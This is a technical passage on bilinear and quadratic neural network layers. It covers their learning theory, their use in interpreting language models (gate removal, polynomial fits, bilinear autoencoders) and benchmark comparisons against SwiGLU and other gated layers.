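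A faster method, proposed for networks with one hidden layer, adds hidden units one at a time and finds each one by solving an eigenvalue problem. Adding a small unit a(w·x)² changes the loss by about a·wᵀGw, where G is the average over the training examples of xxᵀ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. For a given size of a and a vector w of length 1, the loss falls most when w is the eigenvector of G whose eigenvalue has the largest magnitude and a has the opposite sign to that eigenvalue. The number of units in the final network doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

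### How many examples training needs

Each training example gives one linear equation for S, which has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries. When d = 512, we would need 131,328 independent examples to determine S if we knew nothing else about it. With fewer examples, a wide network may fit them perfectly and still learn the wrong function. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove that for almost any set of n inputs, their network can fit arbitrary labels exactly when n is between d and a constant times d². So a training loss of zero is weak evidence that the network has learned a function that generalizes.

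The count is much lower if S has low rank. A symmetric matrix of rank r has r(2d − r + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, which is 2,550 for r = 5 and d = 512. Knowing the signs of the eigenvalues can also lower the count. Suppose we know that S has no negative eigenvalues, and every label is zero. Then xᵀSx = 0 implies Sx = 0, so 512 linearly independent inputs are enough to show that S = 0. If S could have eigenvalues of both signs, we would need all 131,328 equations.

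Theorists study whether gradient descent can benefit from low rank by generating labels with a small "teacher" network and training a wider "student" on them. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) treats this task as matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a matrix from linear measurements, and proves that a student with d hidden units can generalise even when its teacher has fewer. *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) calculates how the probability that the loss has no bad local minima depends on the number of examples, the number of inputs and the teacher's width. Gradient descent also recovers the teacher in practice under the conditions the paper identifies.

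If the teacher's width is proportional to d, S has on the order of d² degrees of freedom even when its rank is well below d. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) derives a formula for the lowest average error any method could achieve in this case. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) studies the error of wide networks that minimise a training loss, in the limit of many inputs.

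### Why weight decay favours few eigenvectors

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the output weights are all 1, this sum is also the trace of S:

‖W‖² = tr(WᵀW) = tr S

S has no negative eigenvalues here, so its trace equals the sum of their absolute values, called the nuclear norm. Weight decay on W is therefore a nuclear-norm penalty on S with strength λ/2.

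A nuclear-norm penalty sets small eigenvalues to zero, whereas a penalty on the squared entries of S only shrinks them. The table compares the two for a target matrix T with four eigenvalues. Each row after the first gives the eigenvalues of the S that minimises ½‖S − T‖² plus that row's penalty.

| Penalty | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 × nuclear norm | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
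| 0.15 × squared entries | 2.31 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The nuclear norm subtracts the same amount from every eigenvalue, stopping at zero, so it removes directions with small eigenvalues. The other penalty divides each eigenvalue by 1.3, which leaves the rank at four. The nuclear norm's effect helps explain why weight decay pushed many small eigenvalues towards zero in Pearce and colleagues' digit classifiers.

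Weight decay also limits overfitting. For Gaussian inputs and a loss function with a bounded slope, Du and Lee show that the gap between test loss and training loss is at most proportional to

‖W‖²√(d/n)

The number of hidden units doesn't appear in this bound. If a network with k₀ hidden units of limited size can do the task, the number of examples needed for a given gap grows in proportion to d·k₀², even if the network being trained is much wider.

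### Strong directions first

Gradient descent can also produce a low-rank matrix without weight decay. Suppose the target matrix is T, the loss is ¼‖S − T‖², and W starts out small. If S has the same eigenvectors as T, each eigenvalue s of S moves towards the corresponding eigenvalue τ of T at the rate

ds/dt = 2s(τ − s)

This is the equation Nema and colleagues found for bilinear networks when the two weight factors are equal. At first, s grows exponentially at a rate of 2τ, so strong directions emerge much earlier than weak ones. The table shows how long s takes to reach half its target from a starting value of 0.0001.

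| Target eigenvalue τ | Time to reach half of τ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 34.5 |

If we stop training at time 10, the network has learned the first two directions almost completely, while the third eigenvalue is still below 0.001.

*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for networks with random starting weights and Gaussian inputs. The teacher's output is a weighted sum of the squares of the input's components along r perpendicular directions, where direction j has strength j^(−α). In the limit of high input dimension, the student learns each direction in a sudden jump, at a time inversely proportional to the direction's strength.

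Together, these jumps can produce a smooth power law. If α is 1, the strengths are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. After t units of time (suitably scaled), the student has learned about t directions, and the remaining error is proportional to

1/(t + 1)² + 1/(t + 2)² + …, which is about 1/t

Doubling the training time therefore halves the error. A student with k hidden units can learn only k directions, so its error levels off at an amount proportional to 1/k. Ben Arous and colleagues note that the combined formula resembles the empirical scaling laws of large language models, in which loss falls as a power of the amount of data and of model size. They also found a power law in a simulation with 3,200 inputs and 2,400 teacher directions.

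If α is below ½, the strengths fall so slowly that no small group of directions accounts for most of the target. The student then needs a width proportional to the teacher's, and training takes about r times as long.

The proof is difficult mainly because a random start mixes the directions, and the student's alignment with one of them can temporarily get worse. Ben Arous and colleagues handle this by comparing the network with two simpler ones whose directions evolve independently. In an ordering that they define for matrices, one stays above the real network and the other stays below it throughout training.

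For α above ½, the student needs about d examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Methods that don't learn new features, including networks whose hidden weights barely move, need at least on the order of d². If all the strengths are equal, the student needs about d·r examples, roughly the number of degrees of freedom in a rank-r matrix. The student's figures are for a modified form of gradient descent that keeps the hidden units' weight vectors perpendicular and fits the strengths at the end. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that ordinary gradient descent follows the same scaling law.

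On real data, the order also depends on how much the inputs vary. For independent Gaussian inputs, and with the average output subtracted, the initial growth rate of a direction is proportional to its eigenvalue times the square of the input variance along it. In the earlier example of 10x₁² + x₂², if x₁ has variance 0.01 and x₂ has variance 4, the rates are proportional to 0.001 and 16. The network then learns x₂² long before x₁², even though x₂² has the smaller eigenvalue.

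### Bilinear layers with separate W, V and P

Some of these results carry over to a bilinear layer with a single output. Each hidden unit is a difference of two squares, one along w + v and one along w − v. If the output weights are fixed and nonzero, a bilinear layer with d hidden units is a squared network with 2d units, d of each sign, as Soltanolkotabi and colleagues require. Changing coordinates from w and v to their sum and difference doesn't create or remove local minima. With squared loss, such a layer has no bad local minima and all its saddles are strict.

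The bilinear layer also avoids the trap that Arjevani and colleagues found at W = 0. When w and v are both near zero, the product (w·x)(v·x) can have either sign, depending on whether w and v point in the same or opposite directions. So as long as the output weights aren't zero, the layer can reduce the loss without changing their signs.

The link between weight decay and the nuclear norm also holds when the output weights are fixed at 1. The symmetric matrix of one hidden unit has eigenvalues ½(w·v + ‖w‖‖v‖) and ½(w·v − ‖w‖‖v‖). Their absolute values sum to ‖w‖‖v‖, which is at most ½(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²). The total weight penalty is therefore at least λ times the nuclear norm of the interaction matrix, and a layer with enough hidden units can reach this minimum. The eigenvalues can have either sign, unlike in Du and Lee's network.

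If training also adjusts P, weight decay favours few hidden units, which isn't quite the same as favouring few eigenvectors. A hidden unit with a single output weight p has a penalty of ½(p² + ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²), whose minimum for a given product c = |p|‖w‖‖v‖ is 1.5c^(2/3). For a logical AND of two perpendicular features, the minimum penalty is 1.5 with one hidden unit, but 1.89 with two squares, one for each eigenvector. Weight decay would therefore favour the single product, even though its interaction matrix has rank two. This calculation treats weight decay as a penalty in the loss, but developers usually train large models with the AdamW optimiser, whose weight decay isn't equivalent to such a penalty.

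Layers in real models also have many outputs that share hidden units, and the conditions that allow narrower layers don't cover this case. Venturi and colleagues prove a theorem for squared networks with any number of outputs, but it requires d(d + 1)/2 hidden units for d inputs. For 512 inputs that is 131,328, about 64 times the 2,048 in each layer of Pearce and colleagues' story model. The theory of learning dynamics also assumes squared loss and Gaussian inputs, while language models learn to predict tokens and their inputs are far from Gaussian. Arjevani and colleagues show how much the Gaussian assumption can matter. For a squared network with ten inputs and one hidden unit, a typical target gives ten nonzero solutions where the loss has zero slope if the inputs are Gaussian. For some other distributions with independent inputs, some targets give 29,524, although many of these may be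 saddle points.

Livni and colleagues show that, under an assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn every squared network whose depth grows in proportion to log d. This is a worst-case result, so gradient descent may still learn the functions that matter in practice, but it means deep networks can't have a general guarantee like the one for a single wide layer. Even for one layer, the guarantees assume steps small enough to keep training stable, which may be hard to ensure in a large bilinear model.

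## Quadratic methods for networks not built from bilinear layers

Most language models in use have ordinary or gated MLPs, and retraining them from scratch with bilinear layers would be expensive. Researchers have instead used quadratic functions on existing models by removing a model's gate through further training, fitting a polynomial to one of its layers, or describing its activations with quadratic features. The table compares these methods with a linear map computed for a single input.

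| Method | What it describes | Where the description is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Training the gate away | The MLPs of a modified model | On every input |
| Fitting a polynomial | A layer of the original model | Usually nowhere, but the average error can be small |
| Bilinear autoencoder | The original model's activations, but not how its layers compute them | Usually nowhere, but the average error can be small |
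| Linear map for one input | The original model | On that input |

### Training the gate away

The gate in a SwiGLU layer computes Swish_β(z) = z·sigmoid(βz). Many open models use β = 1, and β ≈ 1.7 approximates the GELU. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate computes z/2 and the layer is bilinear. The factor of ½ can move into P. One can therefore convert a SwiGLU model to bilinear layers by reducing β to zero and continuing to train the model.

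Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily over 120 million tokens of web text and then trained for another 280 million. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control that had the same training but kept its gate. The gap was still shrinking when training ended. The whole run used one GPU and about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training.

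The control is important because the web text differed from the model's original training data. In an earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues reported these losses on held-out text:

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.559 |
| Gate kept | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Gate removed | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Gate removed | 500 million | 2.354 |

The converted model was 0.156 worse than the control after 105 million tokens and 0.060 worse after 500 million. The control was trained for less time, but it had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, so this probably makes little difference. Without the control, removing the gate would seem to have improved the model. In these earlier runs, setting β to zero at once gave the same final loss as lowering it gradually.

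A similar loss doesn't show that the converted model still uses the original's mechanisms. We can see what the conversion removes by rewriting the original gate:

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2)

Setting β to zero leaves only z/2. At z = 4, the gate's output falls from 3.93 to 2. At z = −4, it changes from −0.07 to −2, so a hidden unit that was almost off now makes a large contribution. Fine-tuning has to compensate for these changes, and it might rebuild the old computation or learn a new one.

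Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend using and studying the converted model itself. That works for a developer who can deploy the converted model. For someone auditing the original, a circuit found in the converted model is only a hypothesis about the original. The auditor could test it by removing the same feature from both models and comparing the effects. The conversion also leaves softmax attention and normalization in place.

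### Fitting a polynomial to a layer

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg leave the model unchanged and calculate the polynomial that best matches a layer. The best match depends on how the inputs are distributed, so they assume a Gaussian with a given mean and covariance. Of all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so choosing it means assuming as little else as possible about the data.

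The Gaussian assumption makes it possible to calculate the polynomial's coefficients without sampling any inputs. To fit a linear function, for example, we need the average product of an input xⱼ and a neuron's output φ(y), where y is the weighted sum that enters the neuron. If xⱼ has mean zero, Stein's lemma gives

E[xⱼφ(y)] = Cov(xⱼ, y)·E[φ′(y)]

The average on the right involves only y, however many inputs the layer has. Belrose and Rigg prove that the averages for higher-degree polynomials also reduce to averages over one variable. These one-variable averages have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU, and can be computed by numerical integration for other activation functions. The method also covers gated linear units.

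We can work out the best quadratic for a ReLU whose input z is standard Gaussian. The coefficient of z is the average slope, which is ½. The coefficient of z² is half the average second derivative. Since the slope jumps by 1 at zero, that average equals the Gaussian density there, 0.399, and the coefficient is about 0.2. The constant is the average output, 0.399, minus the average of 0.2z², which is 0.2:

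ReLU(z) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z²

| z | ReLU | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 15.2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 25.2 |

The quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the ReLU's output, compared with 73% for the best linear function. The quadratic is badly wrong for inputs of ±10, but a standard Gaussian input almost never reaches those values.

The fit is much worse for neurons that are rarely on. If z has mean −2 instead of zero, the neuron is on for 2.3% of inputs, and the best quadratic explains 35% of its variance. A quadratic approximation may therefore miss much of what a layer does with rare features.

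In a layer of ReLU neurons, the quadratic part of the fit is a weighted sum of squares (w·x)², one for each neuron. For any output direction, these add up to an interaction matrix, and we can find its eigenvectors in the usual way.

For gated layers, fitting a quadratic is closely related to training the gate away. If a SwiGLU layer has no biases and its inputs are symmetric about zero, the z/2 part of Swish contributes ½(w·x)(v·x) to each hidden unit, which is already quadratic. The rest of the unit reverses sign when x does, so a quadratic term can't help approximate it. The best quadratic fit therefore has the same interaction matrices as the layer with β set to zero and no fine-tuning, plus a linear term.

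That linear term can be large. In a ReGLU unit (a gated unit with a ReLU gate) whose vectors w and v are perpendicular, the quadratic term accounts for 50% of the output's mean square on standard Gaussian inputs, and the linear term for another 32%. A bilinear layer without biases has no linear term, which helps explain why a converted model needs more training.

### Fits to a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which they trained to classify MNIST digits. They modelled the images as a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the ten classes. People have trouble distinguishing real digits from samples of such a mixture.

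Their formulas also cover mixtures, but the exact quadratic solution required too much computation. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 different squares and pairwise products of pixels, so their covariance matrix would have about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg instead calculated the fit for standard Gaussian inputs and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture, so the quadratic results are not purely closed-form.

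Even at the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. However, this figure comes from the artificial images, not real digits. It also measures average error, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the fit and the network choose the same digit.

During training, the linear fit began to worsen sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and continued to do so until about step 4,000, while the error of the quadratic fit hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network was moving from linear features to largely quadratic ones. Both fits had improved in the first few hundred steps, as if the network were becoming simpler, but this early improvement disappeared when they compared the outputs by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions.

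For the digit 3, the top eigenvector of the quadratic fit slowly turned from noise into a recognisable 3 during training. It was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, after which the network began to overfit and artefacts appeared. So eigenvectors can give readable images for an ordinary ReLU network too, although they describe the fit rather than the network.

Belrose and Rigg used the linear version to check that a fit had found something the network relied on. The linear fit responds to only ten directions in the space of images, and they removed these from the test images one at a time. The ReLU network's accuracy was below 50% with four directions removed and little better than chance with all ten removed, although people could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the linear fit describes the original network, but it doesn't test the quadratic eigenvectors.

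### Autoencoders with quadratic features

Bilinear autoencoders describe a model's activations and don't approximate its layers. Each latent has a symmetric matrix Wᵢ where an SAE feature has a direction, and it computes the quadratic function zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx of an activation x. The autoencoder then uses the same matrices to rebuild the products of the activation's entries:

xxᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ

Suppose a model represents the months of the year as points on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A linear feature is strongest on one side of the circle, so an SAE needs several to cover it. But the quadratic x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at every point, so one rank-two latent can represent the whole circle.

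An activation with 1,024 entries has about a million products, but training doesn't require listing them. Expanding the squared error gives

‖x‖⁴ − 2Σᵢ zᵢ² + Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩

The inner products ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ depend only on the autoencoder's weights, and we can compute them from the vectors that make up each matrix.

Because x and −x have the same products, a bilinear autoencoder can't distinguish an activation from its negative. This is useful if both ends of a direction represent one concept. In the sentiment circuit, however, the not-good and not-bad features lie at almost opposite ends of an axis, and squaring along that axis gives them the same value. A latent can separate them only by combining the axis with another direction that doesn't reverse between them.

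These latents also have no threshold that sets small readings to zero. Instead, a penalty pushes each one to be large on a few inputs and close to a baseline value on the rest. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* argues that squares are naturally selective. Its theorem compares how often a random unit vector x satisfies (w·x)² > τ and w·x > τ. With 1,024 dimensions and τ = ½, (w·x)² exceeds τ about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as w·x does.

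This comparison is misleading because the two conditions are not equally strict. The square exceeds ½ only if w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71, while the linear feature needs only 0.5. If we lower the threshold for the square to ¼, so that both require a magnitude of 0.5, the square passes twice as often as the linear feature.

### Curves and clusters in language models

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (October 2025), Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis first looked for such structures in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They searched for groups of latents that the autoencoder tended to mix together. They then combined the ten strongest members of a group into one quadratic function and plotted activations along its three leading eigenvectors. This projection is linear, so it can't bend a straight arrangement of points into a curve.

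In one of these plots, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and in another, different uses of "new" formed a triangle. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and found that roughly half had some nonlinear structure, although most concepts were mainly linear. They chose the published examples by hand but also showed four latents they had not selected. One of these four responded to words like "global" on one side and words like "believe" on the other, probably without any deeper connection. Quadratic latents can evidently mix unrelated meanings, as eigenvectors do.

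In the May 2026 follow-up, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-0.8B more systematically, comparing latents made of one square, sparse mixtures of squares, and mixtures with no sparsity limit. In the layers they tested, the unlimited mixtures had the lowest reconstruction error and the single squares the highest. They take this as evidence of multidimensional structure in the model. But some improvement is to be expected, because a mixture has more freedom than a single square.

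They also compared bilinear autoencoders with an ordinary SAE. The SAE reconstructs x rather than its products, so they converted its error into an error in the products. If x and its reconstruction both have length 1 and the squared error is s, the error in the products is 2s − s²/2, so an error of 0.2 becomes 0.38. By this measure, the bilinear autoencoders had lower error in most layers.

The comparison favours bilinear autoencoders because the SAE was not trained to reconstruct products and could use only 32 features at a time, while a bilinear autoencoder has no such limit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that quadratic features give a shorter description of the activations.

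The sparse mixtures had low rank partly by design, because each combined only about 16 squares on average. The unlimited mixtures had high rank, so Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless the design requires it.

Many individual examples are still suggestive. One latent places uses of "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another is positive on the word "for" in phrases like "for example" and negative in other contexts. But Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so we don't know whether the model's later layers use these arrangements. Changing activations along a curve might affect the output no differently from changing them along a straight line.

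Bilinear autoencoders depend on data much as SAEs do. Both papers emphasise that a latent's geometry comes from weights alone, but these are the autoencoder's weights, which it learned from recorded activations.

### Linear maps for one input

Another approach keeps the original model and its exact output, but only for one input at a time. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write an entire transformer as a linear map whose coefficients depend on the input. They run the model once and fix every quantity that makes it nonlinear. Attention weights and the divisors in LayerNorm become constants, and each activation function becomes multiplication by a fixed ratio:

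φ(z) = (φ(z)/z)·z

Every step is then linear, apart from biases, so the steps multiply together into one map that includes every layer and reproduces the model's output exactly.

The function x² illustrates the drawback. At x = 3, the ratio is 3, so the linear map is 3x and gives the correct value of 9. At x = 4, the same map gives 12 instead of 16. It is also inaccurate for small changes around x = 3, where x² has a slope of 6 and the map has a slope of 3. Treating the attention weights as fixed also leaves their origin unexplained, as in Sharkey's path expansion.

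The full map is also very large, with 9.7 billion coefficients for 128 tokens of 768 entries each. Atad and colleagues reduce it to a table with one number for each pair of input and output tokens. In one version, the numbers give each input token's contribution to a chosen logit and add up to that logit, apart from biases. Atad and colleagues report that, in tests that perturb the input, such tables reflect the model's behaviour better than earlier ways of combining attention matrices.

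For a bilinear layer, the same Q gives this kind of linear map for every input x, because the map's coefficients at x are the entries of Qx.

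## Performance against SwiGLU and other gated layers

Training a model with bilinear layers from the start avoids the uncertainty of converting an existing one, but may result in a higher loss. With the same amount of training data, bilinear language models usually do slightly worse than SwiGLU models and clearly better than ReLU models. This evidence comes from models with 30 million to 500 million parameters, which are small by current standards.

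### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison can favour one layer by giving it more weights, training data or computation, or better tuning. The number of weights is easy to match by adjusting the hidden width, as Shazeer did. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers of the same width already have the same number of weights.

Bilinear and SwiGLU layers also need almost the same amount of arithmetic. In a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, each token takes 3.1 million multiplications by weights, while the gate processes only 2,048 numbers. But a program may write those numbers to memory and read them back before applying the gate, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Training time therefore depends partly on how well programmers have optimised the code for each layer.

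Because of this, a comparison at equal data can give a different result from one at equal training time. Equal data is the better test if text is scarce, and equal time if computing is the main expense.

Tuning is the hardest thing to equalise when comparing layers. Different layers may need different learning rates, but researchers usually reuse settings from an existing training setup. No separate tuning of the bilinear layer is reported for any of the language-model tests below, so the results may slightly understate how well it can perform.

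### Tests at about 220 million parameters

Shazeer trained transformers with eight kinds of MLP layer to fill in missing stretches of web text. He matched the models for number of weights and amount of computation, and trained them all the same way. Narang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), as part of a much larger test of changes to the transformer. They call the bilinear layer LiGLU.

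The table gives the loss on held-out text. The full runs lasted 524,288 training steps, or about 34 billion tokens, and the short runs lasted an eighth as long. Each short-run figure is an average of four runs for Shazeer and five for Narang and colleagues, with the spread between runs in brackets. Each full-run figure comes from a single run. Shazeer's losses aren't comparable with those of Narang and colleagues.

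| Layer | Shazeer, short | Shazeer, full | Narang and colleagues, short | Narang and colleagues, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 | 2.182 (0.005) | 1.838 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 | 2.179 (0.003) | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 | 2.186 (0.003) | 1.847 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 | 2.174 (0.003) | 1.814 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 | 2.149 (0.005) | 1.798 |
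| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 | 2.145 (0.004) | 1.803 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 | 2.130 (0.006) | 1.792 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 | 2.127 (0.003) | 1.789 |

In the full runs, the bilinear layer's loss was 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's in Shazeer's test and 0.009 higher in the repeat. An increase of 0.012 in loss raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 1.2%. Differences this small between single runs could be due to chance. However, SwiGLU and GEGLU also beat the bilinear layer in both sets of short runs, and in the repeat the gaps were several times the uncertainty in the averages, so their advantage is probably real. It is less clear whether the bilinear layer or ReGLU is better, because their order in the full runs differed between the two tests.

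The gap to SwiGLU shrank with longer training in both cases, from 0.016 to 0.012 and from 0.022 to 0.009. If this trend is real, short experiments overestimate how much removing the gate hurts performance.

Most of the benefit of gated layers seems to come from multiplying the two branches, not from the gate's nonlinear function. The bilinear layer got 71% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU in Shazeer's test and 82% in the repeat. It also beat the original GLU, whose sigmoid gate can only scale the other branch by a factor between 0 and 1.

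The agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence because Shazeer was an author of both papers and both teams used the same codebase. Narang and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested didn't help, and that many that did were minor or came from this codebase. They conjecture that such gains may depend strongly on implementation details. Both tests also used encoder-decoder models, in which one network processes the input and another generates the output, whereas the later tests used models that predict the next token.

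### Results on other tasks

Both teams then fine-tuned their models on language tasks, and Narang and colleagues also trained models from scratch to translate English into German. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, language understanding (Shazeer) | 83.80 | 83.79 | 84.36 |
| SuperGLUE, harder language understanding (Shazeer) | 72.76 | 73.81 | 74.56 |
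| SQuAD, exact answers about a passage (Shazeer) | 83.18 | 83.82 | 83.42 |
| SuperGLUE (Narang and colleagues) | 71.66 | 75.34 | 76.00 |
| XSum, summarising news (Narang and colleagues) | 17.78 | 17.97 | 18.20 |
| WebQuestions, answers from memory (Narang and colleagues) | 23.02 | 24.34 | 24.34 |
| WMT'14, translation (Narang and colleagues) | 26.62 | 26.53 | 27.02 |

SwiGLU scored higher than the bilinear layer on five of the seven tests, the same on one and lower on one. These scores are noisier than the losses. Shazeer fine-tuned each model once and reported the best checkpoint for each task. Earlier measurements of an almost identical model gave a standard deviation between runs of 0.2 on GLUE, 0.4 on SuperGLUE and 0.3 on SQuAD, so the bilinear layer's lead on SQuAD could easily be chance.

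### Equal data and equal time

Pearce and colleagues compared three layers in a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. They reported these losses:

| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs, but its advantage almost disappeared when the two were compared at equal training time. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage when data is abundant.

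The result at equal training time probably depends on Pearce and colleagues' software. SwiGLU could lose its 6% advantage only if each training step took about 6% longer, but the gate adds far less than 6% to the arithmetic. In the repeat of Shazeer's test, the bilinear model completed 3.59 steps per second and the SwiGLU model 3.53, which is 1.7% fewer. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient implementation, such as one that fuses several operations into one GPU step, could change the result. With well-optimised code, SwiGLU would keep most of its advantage.

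They don't report how much the results varied between runs, although they say the results held at every size they tried. They also describe Shazeer's experiments as evidence about "large models", but those models had about 220 million parameters, which is no longer large.

### Replacing attention as well

In January 2026, Riggs reported training four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He measured how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

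The choice between bilinear and SwiGLU layers made almost no difference. Bilinear attention was less data-efficient, and the fully bilinear variant needed about 4% more batches. That variant also had about 10% more parameters, because each head has a second set of query and key matrices, so it might do worse in a comparison at equal size.

Riggs compared numbers of batches instead of training times. The softmax models ran much faster because they used a highly optimised GPU program, and no such program existed for his bilinear attention. He assumed that both kinds would take equally long per step if they were equally well optimised. For long texts, bilinear attention could be faster, since its computation can grow linearly with length.

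Other results from the same project show how uncertain the 4% figure is. In models the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because his codebase's settings were carefully tuned for softmax attention at that size. He also tried differential attention, a published method whose developers claim it needs about 36% less data than ordinary attention. In his setup it did about 100% worse, perhaps because of its settings or a programming error. If the result for a published method can be that far off, the result for bilinear attention could also be off by much more than 4%. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

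### The gap in terms of training

Differences in loss are easier to interpret when converted into extra training. In Shazeer's test, the bilinear model's loss fell by 0.312 between the short and full runs, which were three doublings of steps apart, or about 0.104 per doubling. At that rate, making up a difference of 0.012 would take about 8% more steps, and making up the difference in the repeat would take about 5% more. Later doublings usually help less than earlier ones, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

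| Test | Parameters | Bilinear loss minus SwiGLU loss | Extra training to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 30 million | 0.016 | 6% |
| Shazeer | about 220 million | 0.012 | about 8% |
| Narang and colleagues | 223 million | 0.009 | about 5% |
| Riggs, with softmax attention | about 500 million | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The gap in loss is smaller for the larger models in the table, but this doesn't establish that the gap shrinks with size, because the tests used different data, tasks and training recipes, and Riggs ran each of his models only once.

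Better training recipes can matter much more than a bilinear layer's 5–8% disadvantage. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) keep weight vectors and activations at length 1 and change the optimiser to suit. Their 30-billion-parameter model needed about half as many training tokens as an unnormalized model to reach the same loss. A SwiGLU model could benefit from such recipes too.

### Small datasets and images

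Bilinear networks seem to be at a greater disadvantage when trained repeatedly on a small dataset. On images of house numbers, χ-nets sometimes stopped improving while ReLU networks kept improving with longer training. Abohwo and Mosen's bilinear network also fell behind the best gated ones on Fashion-MNIST, which has only 70,000 images.

In the repeat of Shazeer's test, the bilinear model did clearly worse than every other gated model only on translation, where it scored 26.53 and the others scored between 26.87 and 27.12. The translation models trained on about 9.8 billion tokens, far more than the dataset contains, so they must have seen the same sentences many times. The result fits the pattern, but it is a single score with no measure of its spread.

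Nobody has established why repetition would hurt bilinear networks more. One possibility is that a quadratic function fits accidental patterns in the training data and then gives extreme outputs on new inputs, because it can't level off. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the bilinear network fell further behind in loss than in accuracy, which can happen when a network assigns very high probability to wrong answers.

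Depth doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Chrysos and colleagues built a deep image classifier with products and no activation functions, and it was nearly as accurate as the original network.

### Training stability

A bilinear layer's output grows with the square of its input, so it can become very large. SwiGLU has the same problem when its gate input z is large and positive, because Swish(z) is then close to z. The table compares one hidden unit of each kind.

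| Sums in the two branches | ReLU (first sum only) | SwiGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 24.8 | 25 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| −50 and −50 | 0 | about 0 | 2,500 |

When the gate's sum is large in magnitude, SwiGLU and bilinear layers differ greatly only if that sum is negative. The SwiGLU unit's output is then close to zero, while the bilinear unit can still produce a large output.

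Large products can also reinforce themselves during training. The gradient for w is proportional to v·x, and the gradient for v is proportional to w·x, so a large value in one branch causes large updates to the other branch's weights. If w and v align, the unit squares the input's component along their shared direction, and an unusual input can produce a very large output.

Such outliers cause the most trouble when developers store numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. One common 8-bit format has a maximum of 448, so it can hold 21 × 21 = 441 but not 22 × 22 = 484. Software can scale down a whole set of numbers so that the largest fits, but this leaves less precision for the small ones, so a single outlier can make many ordinary values less accurate.

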